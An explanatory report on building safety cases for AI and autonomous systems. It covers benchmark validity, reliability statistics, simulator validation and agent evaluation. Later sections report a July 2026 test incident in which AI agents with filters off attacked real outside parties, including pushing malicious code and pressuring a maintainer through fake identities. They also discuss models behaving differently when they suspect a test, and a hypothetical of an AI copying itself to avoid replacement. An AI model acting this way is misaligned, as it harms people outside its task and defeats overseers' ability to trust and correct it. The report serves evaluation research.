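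The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, using 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

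Simulated patients were little better as predictors. Their results were weakly related to the actions real people chose, and not at all to the conditions people named. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The *MedRoundsQA* results therefore deserve some caution, since a model that does badly with a simulated patient might do better or worse with a real one.

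The study is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and its scenarios covered mostly common conditions. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with members of the public and newer models, so the figures should not be used as estimates for a chatbot released today.

Newer studies cover parts of the problem. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) put 115,200 queries to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and reports that the style of language patients use to describe their illness doesn't change the diagnosis. Each query already contained the patient's history, so the study can't show what happens when people leave things out. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions.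 The doctors didn't know that some of the model's answers had deliberately been left wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

Better models may well have narrowed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. But a company that claims its chatbot is safe for the public has to show this in tests with members of the public, because exam questions and simulated patients have not proved good substitutes.

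### Do answers about behaviour predict behaviour?

Some benchmarks are meant to measure how a model will behave rather than what it knows. Many of them work like a questionnaire. TrustLLM, for instance, tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Nearly any current model can pick the right answer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires lack construct validity for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act, for example by sending emails or running code. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire requires assuming that the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold (the software that connects it to its tools), and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. The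 second assumption is doubtful for many kinds of test, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They imagine a questionnaire in which a model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A real agent would receive a stream of office messages about lunch, fire safety and a software update, and would have to infer that it was about to be replaced. It could also do many things besides answering yes or no. The two situations differ in what the model receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes the information.

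These differences are a reason to doubt questionnaires, but they don't prove that questionnaires fail. Psychologists can use extraversion questionnaires because people who score highly also tend to act extraverted. Researchers could test for the same correlation in AI agents, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still open. Until there is good evidence of such a correlation, a safety case can treat bad answers as a warning, but good answers are weak evidence that an agent will behave well.

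### What an average can hide

If 20 out of 1,000 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency, a chatbot that misses all 20 and gets everyone else right will score 98 per cent. In the ChatGPT Health study, a less extreme example, the tool was right on 80 per cent of the 60 basic cases, but its errors were concentrated among the most and least urgent. Only four of the 60 were unambiguous emergencies, so the average contained very little information about the most dangerous kind of error.

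*PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient-safety incidents, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both reached the right verdict in nearly all cases. But GPT-5 almost never passed an ambiguous case on to a human, which is what a hospital would most need from a model that was unsure.

One remedy is to build a test set from known hazards. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used real cases reported to the authorities because someone had triaged them wrongly. The symptom checker scored 91 per cent for accuracy and 94 per cent for safety. These figures are better evidence about dangerous errors than an average over textbook cases would be, but a set of past mistakes can't include the new kinds of mistake an AI system might make.

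Most benchmarks measure capability, but a safety case usually needs evidence of reliability. An average score can also hide inconsistency. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. Among all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage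 points.

Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. The results are still relevant to regulated work, particularly where a model has to read images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

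### What a benchmark should document

The checklist below is based on the recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* and also covers the problems that the other studies found. A regulator would need all of this information before relying on a score.

| Subject | What the documentation should contain |
|---|---|
| Property | A precise definition of what the benchmark measures, and what it leaves out |
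| Tasks | Where the tasks came from, how the makers chose them, and which parts of the operating domain are missing |
| Reference standard | Who set the right answers, and how often those people disagreed |
| Scoring | The error rate of any automatic scorer, and results in more than one answer format |
| Contamination | When the makers published the items, and results on similar items that they kept private |
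| Audit | Known flaws, and the scores with the flawed items removed |
| Link to real use | Evidence that higher scores go with better results for real users, or in a realistic setting |
| Dangerous errors | Separate results for each hazard, with the number of cases behind each |
| Consistency | Results across repeated attempts and reworded tasks |
| Uncertainty | The sample size, and error bars on every main score |
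| System tested | The exact version of the model, its settings, its tools and the date |

The link to real use is probably the hardest item to supply, because it requires a study of users or of the system in operation. Work by Bean and colleagues suggests that it also matters most for a chatbot. For a narrow component, such as the stop-sign detector, the test can be almost the same as the component's actual task. A score on well-chosen, unseen images is then direct evidence for a claim about the detector, though not about the whole car.

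Benchmarks that fall short of this standard still have uses. If the scoring is sound, a low score can rule a model out before anyone spends money on a trial. Developers can use a benchmark to choose between candidate models or to find the kinds of task on which a model is weak. They can also rerun it whenever a supplier updates the underlying model, and treat a sudden drop in the score as a reason to stop and investigate.

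## How much testing does it take to show that a failure is rare?

A test can use realistic tasks and score them correctly but still have too few trials to support a safety claim. Suppose an alarm works in all 50 trials. An alarm that fails once in every 40 uses on average would pass this test 28 per cent of the time, so the perfect result doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate the test can establish, and that limit is easy to calculate.

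### The zero-failure bound

Assume that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a single trial succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

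```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
        p ≈ 3/n     (for large n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3)
```

For the alarm, 50 perfect trials give a limit of just under 6 per cent. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 100 uses, the manufacturer needs 299 trials without a failure. For once in 10,000 uses, it needs 29,956.

For civil airliners, engineers most often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would require running one copy of the system without failure for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years.

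The 95 per cent figure means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this system is better than the limit, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew about the system beforehand. An assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence has to replace the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

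A good system can also fail the test. If the alarm's true failure rate is one in 20,000 uses, half the criterion of one in 10,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 29,956 trials without a failure. If its failure rate is a tenth of the criterion, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer therefore needs either a system that is much safer than the criterion requires or a test that allows for some failures.

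### When some trials fail

If a few trials fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would happen 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many trials each claim needs for 95 per cent confidence.

| Failures seen | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30,000 | 3.0 billion hours |
| 1 | 473 | 47,400 | 4.7 billion hours |
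| 2 | 628 | 63,000 | 6.3 billion hours |
| 5 | 1,049 | 105,000 | 10.5 billion hours |

The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400. This gives a system that fails once in 10,000 uses a second chance to pass, which raises its total probability of passing from 5 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The probability rises further if the tester keeps extending the test until the results look good.

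The cost of testing AI agents creates a strong temptation to stop early. A single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). At $200 a task, 30,000 trials would cost $6 million. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that it says keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money, but a safety case that relies on such a stopping rule has to state the rule and allow for it in the confidence figure.

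### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. The report treated each mile as a trial and compared driverless cars with American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

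| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

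The bottom row assumes that the cars are 20 per cent better and gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the cars are only 5 per cent better, the distance needed to detect the difference in deaths rises to 215 billion miles, because halving the gap between the cars' rate and the human rate roughly quadruples the miles required. A modest improvement over human drivers could save many lives and still be practically impossible to demonstrate before release.

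A large fleet could cover these distances faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far without human drivers. But a fleet of that size on public roads is already a commercial service, so the public would be exposed to the risk while the company was still measuring it.

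### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Two 1993 papers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why the one-in-a-billion target is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

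In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

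Both papers considered whether developers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the failure rate as it falls. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last bug before each program met the target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

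Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four.

A good development process can't make up for the missing test evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a company whose method has produced n products, all successful. An assessor who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92 per cent, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion claim needs. Mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

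The good record of aircraft software suggests that some developers have built software this reliable. The claim is that testing could not have shown this before the aircraft entered service. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they say that the limit depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and how much testing is feasible.

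Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years applies to a flight-control system that processes ten inputs a second. They found that testing to the same standard takes 16 days if a system receives one input a month and can process a test input in a tenth of a second. Many AI models are closer to this case than to flight control, because they answer occasional questions and developers can run thousands of tests in parallel.

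The difficulty is then in judging the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini similarly say that cheap computing has made the number of tests less of a problem and the trustworthiness of the test set-up and scoring more of one. If an automatic scorer misses half of all failures, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

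### Three ways the simple formula goes wrong

The calculations so far assume independent trials, drawn from real use, on a system that doesn't change. Tests of AI systems often break all three assumptions.

**Grouped items.** A developer who needs 1,000 test items may write 100 scenarios and make ten variants of each. A model that fails on one variant is then more likely to fail on the other nine, so the 1,000 items contain less information than 1,000 separate ones. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the size of the groups and on how strongly results within a group are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the variants are no more alike than any other items, and 1 means that all ten always pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5:

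```
design effect   = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation
                = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5
                = 5.5
effective items = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182
```

A perfect score on 1,000 independent items supports a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. If correlation leaves only 182 effective items, the limit rises to 1.6 per cent. The design effect was originally developed to correct averages, and it is if anything slightly cautious for a perfect score. Estimating the correlation is harder, because a test without failures can't show whether failures come in groups. The developer has to use results from earlier versions or similar models.

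Asking a model the same question several times also creates groups. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards institute NIST in February 2026, compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83 per cent. One task was solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across attempts than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. An evaluator would therefore learn little from repeating a table question and more from writing a new one.

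NIST also distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well the model does on the test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population. A safety case nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

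Both NIST and Luettgau and colleagues at the UK institute recommend statistical models that represent the groups explicitly. In the UK version, results from one group help to estimate the others, so the estimates are usable even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. This assumes that the groups are reasonably alike. If a model is bad at one dangerous subject and good at everything else, pooling the results can pull the estimate for that subject towards the average and make the model look safer there than it is.

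These methods mainly improve estimates of average performance. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives advice on running benchmarks, and NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, has added guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). But whoever writes a safety case still has to calculate the number of trials from the acceptance criterion.

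A failure rate measured in testing can be wrong for real use if the mix of cases is different. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 hard cases and 1 in 10,000 easy ones. If 1 per cent of the test cases are hard, it will fail about once in 5,000 trials. If 10 per cent of the cases in real use are hard, it will fail about once in 900. More testing with the same mix would measure the first rate more precisely but would not correct for the difference. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, whose reliability can differ greatly between sites. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

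Test results apply only to the version of the system that produced them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability evidence to come from the same version of the software, with at least some road testing for each new one. This applies even to repairs. If a developer finds one failure in 30,000 trials and fixes it, they can't just drop the failure and count the other 29,999 trials as successes for the new version, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to regain the lost confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. The case for starting again is even stronger when an AI model has been retrained.

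### Using what the assessor already knows

Because testing alone is so slow, it makes sense to add other evidence, and Bayesian statistics is one way to combine it with test results. The assessor writes down how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, which is called the prior, and then updates it with the results.

The conclusion can easily depend more on the prior than on the testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will be failure-free. To give even odds of a million failure-free hours after the same test, the assessor essentially has to believe the claim already. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so they often choose a mathematically convenient curve, and that choice can decide the result.

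**Conservative Bayesian inference** asks for less. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' target. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After a test with no failures, that confidence is:

```
                    θ(1 − ε)^n
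  ---------------------------------------------
       θ(1 − ε)^n  +  (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n

  θ = confidence in the target before the test
  ε = the engineers' target failure rate
  p = the failure rate to be ruled out
  n = trials without a failure
```

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to the RAND example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They assumed that the engineers were aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and asked how many miles without a death would show that the car was at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the car met the target would need 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, while one who was 10 per cent confident would need 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who was 50 per cent confident would need 273 million, which is close to RAND's figure.

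The method can cut the driving required by three-quarters, but only if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car is 100 times safer than it needs to be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or from the record of similar systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, justifying 90 per cent confidence would take a record of eight successes out of eight, with evidence that all eight systems met their targets. No driverless-car company could have had such a record when the technology was new.

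The saving also disappears when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the RAND method. Their method also cannot support a claim stricter than the original target, however many failure-free miles are driven, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than that.

With this method, an assessor can carry some evidence over to an updated car. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has the strong prior belief that the new version meets the target.

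Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, look at records that lack detail. Their example is a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. If the log records only that the monitor made four mistakes, the assessor can't tell which were unnecessary braking and which were failures to brake. They find that even a cautious analysis of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic results. An assumption that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another, so the assessor needs a proof that it is cautious for the particular question being asked.

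### Testing the rare cases more often

Another remedy is **oversampling**, which means including more of the dangerous cases in the test than occur in real use, and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a factory robot can hit someone only when a person steps into its path, which happens in one working cycle out of 1,000. To show that the robot hits someone in fewer than one cycle in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 ordinary test cycles, almost all with nobody in the way. If the manufacturer instead puts a dummy in the robot's path in every trial, it has to show only that the robot fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, which takes 299 trials.

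This thousandfold reduction in trials depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If people step into the robot's path once in every 200 cycles, the same 299 trials support a limit of one in 20,000, which misses the target. The staged cases must also resemble the real ones. A dummy that stands still in good light is little help in predicting what the robot will do when a person in dark clothing trips and falls. And the manufacturer has to know all the dangerous cases, since oversampling gives no information about a hazard left out of the test. Salako and Muhammad similarly point out that methods for speeding up the search for rare driving situations typically need detailed data or a validated model of the traffic.

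### Counting less serious events

The last remedy is to count something more common than the harm itself. By RAND's figures, it takes 275 million miles to show that a car matches the human death rate, but only 1.6 million to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) of Adelard proposed counting crashes for this reason. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags would still prevent deaths in most crashes of driverless cars.

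Driverless cars may have different kinds of crash from human drivers, who had about 174 reported crashes for every death in the RAND data. If a driverless car had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill someone, it would look much safer on crash figures but cause 50 per cent more deaths. A safety case that counts crashes therefore also needs evidence of their severity, such as the speed and direction of each impact.

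The comparison can also be biased against self-driving cars, because many minor crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give an estimated total of 382 crashes for every 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. A company that records every minor crash its cars are in could look worse than human drivers if it used the lower figure.

Disengagements, when a human supervisor takes over from the car, are even more common but are a poorer substitute. Zhao and colleagues point out that supervisors sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the car improves, supervisors may pay less attention or trust it more, and take over less often even when they should. Fewer disengagements could therefore mean a safer car, less alert supervisors, or both. If regulators used the number of disengagements as a safety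 target, companies would also have a reason to discourage supervisors from taking over.

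## Do results from a test environment hold in real use?

Much of the testing behind a safety case takes place in a simulator, on a test track or in an isolated computer system, because testing in real use is slower, more expensive and more dangerous. A safety case that relies on these tests has to show that the system would behave the same way in real use. Engineers have a fairly well-developed method of showing this for vehicles, but evaluators are still working one out for language models.

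### When is a simulator credible?

A simulator for a driverless car combines models of the road, the weather, the traffic, the car and its sensors. Developers can replace some of these models with the real thing, for instance by connecting the car's actual computer to a simulated street.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, has an annex on when simulated results count as evidence. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, but the 2022 text is still a useful guide to what an assessor needs from the manufacturer:

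- a stated scope, with the purpose of the simulator, its simplifying assumptions, and the scenarios in which the manufacturer has checked it
- validation, which means running the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, then comparing measurements such as the car's position, its speed and the moment it starts to brake
- an estimate of the error from the input data, the model's parameters and the structure of the model, with a safety margin to match
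- version control, so that the manufacturer can trace every result to the version and settings that produced it, and can repeat any run exactly.

The assessment ends by defining an envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the simulator may support the case for approval.

Manufacturers can validate the parts of a simulator separately or together, and there are good reasons to do both. If the simulated camera reacts too late and the simulated brakes are too strong, the two errors may cancel out and the car may stop in the right place. A check on the whole simulator would then miss both errors, which might not cancel out at another speed.

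The 2022 text sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the limit and has to justify it. The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but it can decide whether to run its own physical tests.

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers vehicle systems that assist a human driver, has similar principles but words most of them as recommendations. If simulated and physical results don't match well enough, the assessor may ask for new tests, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

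For driverless cars, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed global regulation, would require simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, which could limit the effect of a bad simulator. But assessors might also rely on simulation for their own checks, because the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for guidance on the UN rules, would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the simulator's scope and capability. An assessor who used the manufacturer's simulator would repeat any error in it.

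### An error of 0.3 seconds

A made-up example shows how a simulator's error can change a safety conclusion. A car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) in the rain when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. In the simulator, the car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. On a real wet road, drops on the camera lens increase this to 0.8 seconds. In both cases, the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It stops after 26.25 metres in the simulator, but would need 30.75 metres on the real road and so would hit the pedestrian.

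```
stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

simulator:  15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26.25 m   (stops 3.75 m short)
real road:  15 × 0.8 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 30.75 m   (hits the pedestrian)
```

The real car is still moving at about 11 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

More simulation would not reveal the problem, because every run contains the same error. If the company ran 30,000 variations of this scenario without a collision, the zero-failure formula would seem to show that the car hits the pedestrian less than once in 10,000 times, but that rate would apply only to the simulator.

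Validation could miss the error too. Suppose the company compares the simulator with 95 real tests on dry roads, where the delay is wrong by 0.02 seconds, and five on wet roads, where it is wrong by 0.3 seconds. The average error is 0.034 seconds, or half a metre at this speed, which is well within the 3.75-metre margin. The company would have to report the error separately for each condition to see that the simulator is unsafe for testing in rain.

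It could then correct the camera model and validate it again, or take rain out of the simulator's scope and rely on track tests. It could also assume the longer delay and limit the car's speed. At 50 km/h in the rain, the car would stop in 27.2 metres even with a delay of 0.8 seconds.

### What tests of language models leave out

Engineers know roughly which quantities matter when a car brakes, so they know what to compare between a test and real use. It is less clear which features of a language model's surroundings affect its behavior. Tests of models and agents usually have some of the following artificial parts, each of which omits something found in real use.

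| Part of the test | What it leaves out | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: an isolated computer system in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside | Most of the internet, staff who would notice an attack, lasting consequences | An agent may seem more dangerous because nobody is defending the system, or less capable because it lacks its usual tools |
| Simulated user: a second language model that plays a person | The variety of real people, and the things they forget to mention | A model may seem easier to use than it is, as happened with simulated patients |
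| Staged task: a job that the evaluator has written, often with a known solution | Interruptions, unclear instructions, weeks of earlier work | A model may do better than it would on a messier job, or notice that the job is a test |

Evaluators can make a sandbox more realistic by connecting it to the real internet, but then the agent can affect people outside the test.

### The July 2026 incident

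In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. To see what the models could do at their best, the institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

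Flaws in the test contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. They then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

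The companies and the institute may also have had different expectations of the test. A source told Axios that the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

The rate of 9 bad runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

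Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside company, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In its later investigation, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

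### Evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model can also be right about one part of a test and wrong about another. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in the July incident, an agent concluded in its written reasoning that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real. The agent still seems to have treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

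Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This works only as long as they can follow that reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

Good behaviour can be much weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent scenarios but mentions a possible test in 960 of them. If these suspicions don't affect its behaviour, the result supports a rate of bad behaviour below 0.3 per cent. If they might, only the other 40 scenarios are informative about real use, and they support only a rate below 7.2 per cent. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without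 saying so.

When the institute replayed the July scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Either cause would produce good behaviour in tests, and the main difference would be in how the models behave in real use.

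Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even if the model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These findings cast doubt on the argument that a model attacking people it takes to be fictional is no more worrying than someone playing a violent video game. Anthropic's four incidents also support the recommendation, since a model that attacks whatever it believes to be simulated will do real damage when the belief is wrong.

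A safety case should treat a model's attack during a test as a defeater for the claim that the model respects its limits, and the developer has to answer it. If a model behaved well but suspected it was being tested, the result supports only the weaker claim that the model can behave well when it thinks someone is watching.

### More realistic tests and data from real use

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise, for example by basing tasks on real work and removing details that only a test would contain. Finding all these details is difficult. UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of the agent's human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

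Realism can also conflict with safety, as the July incident showed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which language models simulated the whole scenario, so that nothing the agent did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation is much safer than using the live internet, but the agent sees only what another model has made up, and mistakes in that material may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

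Evaluators can also vary what they tell the model and see whether its behaviour changes. When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed the evaluators.

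The most direct check is to compare test results with records of real use. A European Commission regulation already requires something like this for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must report every year on how their vehicles perform on the road, and show that this is consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicles went on sale. A developer of a language model could check whether its agents misuse login details about as often in customers' work as they did in the sandbox.

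This comparison, like all operational evidence, comes too late for the first release. Customers may refuse to let the developer read their records, and some test conditions have no equivalent in real use. The configurations in the July incident were not commercially available, so no customer records existed to compare them with.

Large collections of records are also hard to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the search relied partly on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it could have missed incidents that Claude fails to recognise.

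### When a weak test makes a model look harmless

**Under-elicitation** happens when a test fails to bring out what a model can do. The evaluator may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool, kept safeguards on or stopped the agent too soon. This matters most when a safety case claims that a model can't do something dangerous. If an agent needs a day to break into a network and the evaluator stops it after an hour, the result will wrongly suggest that it can't break in.

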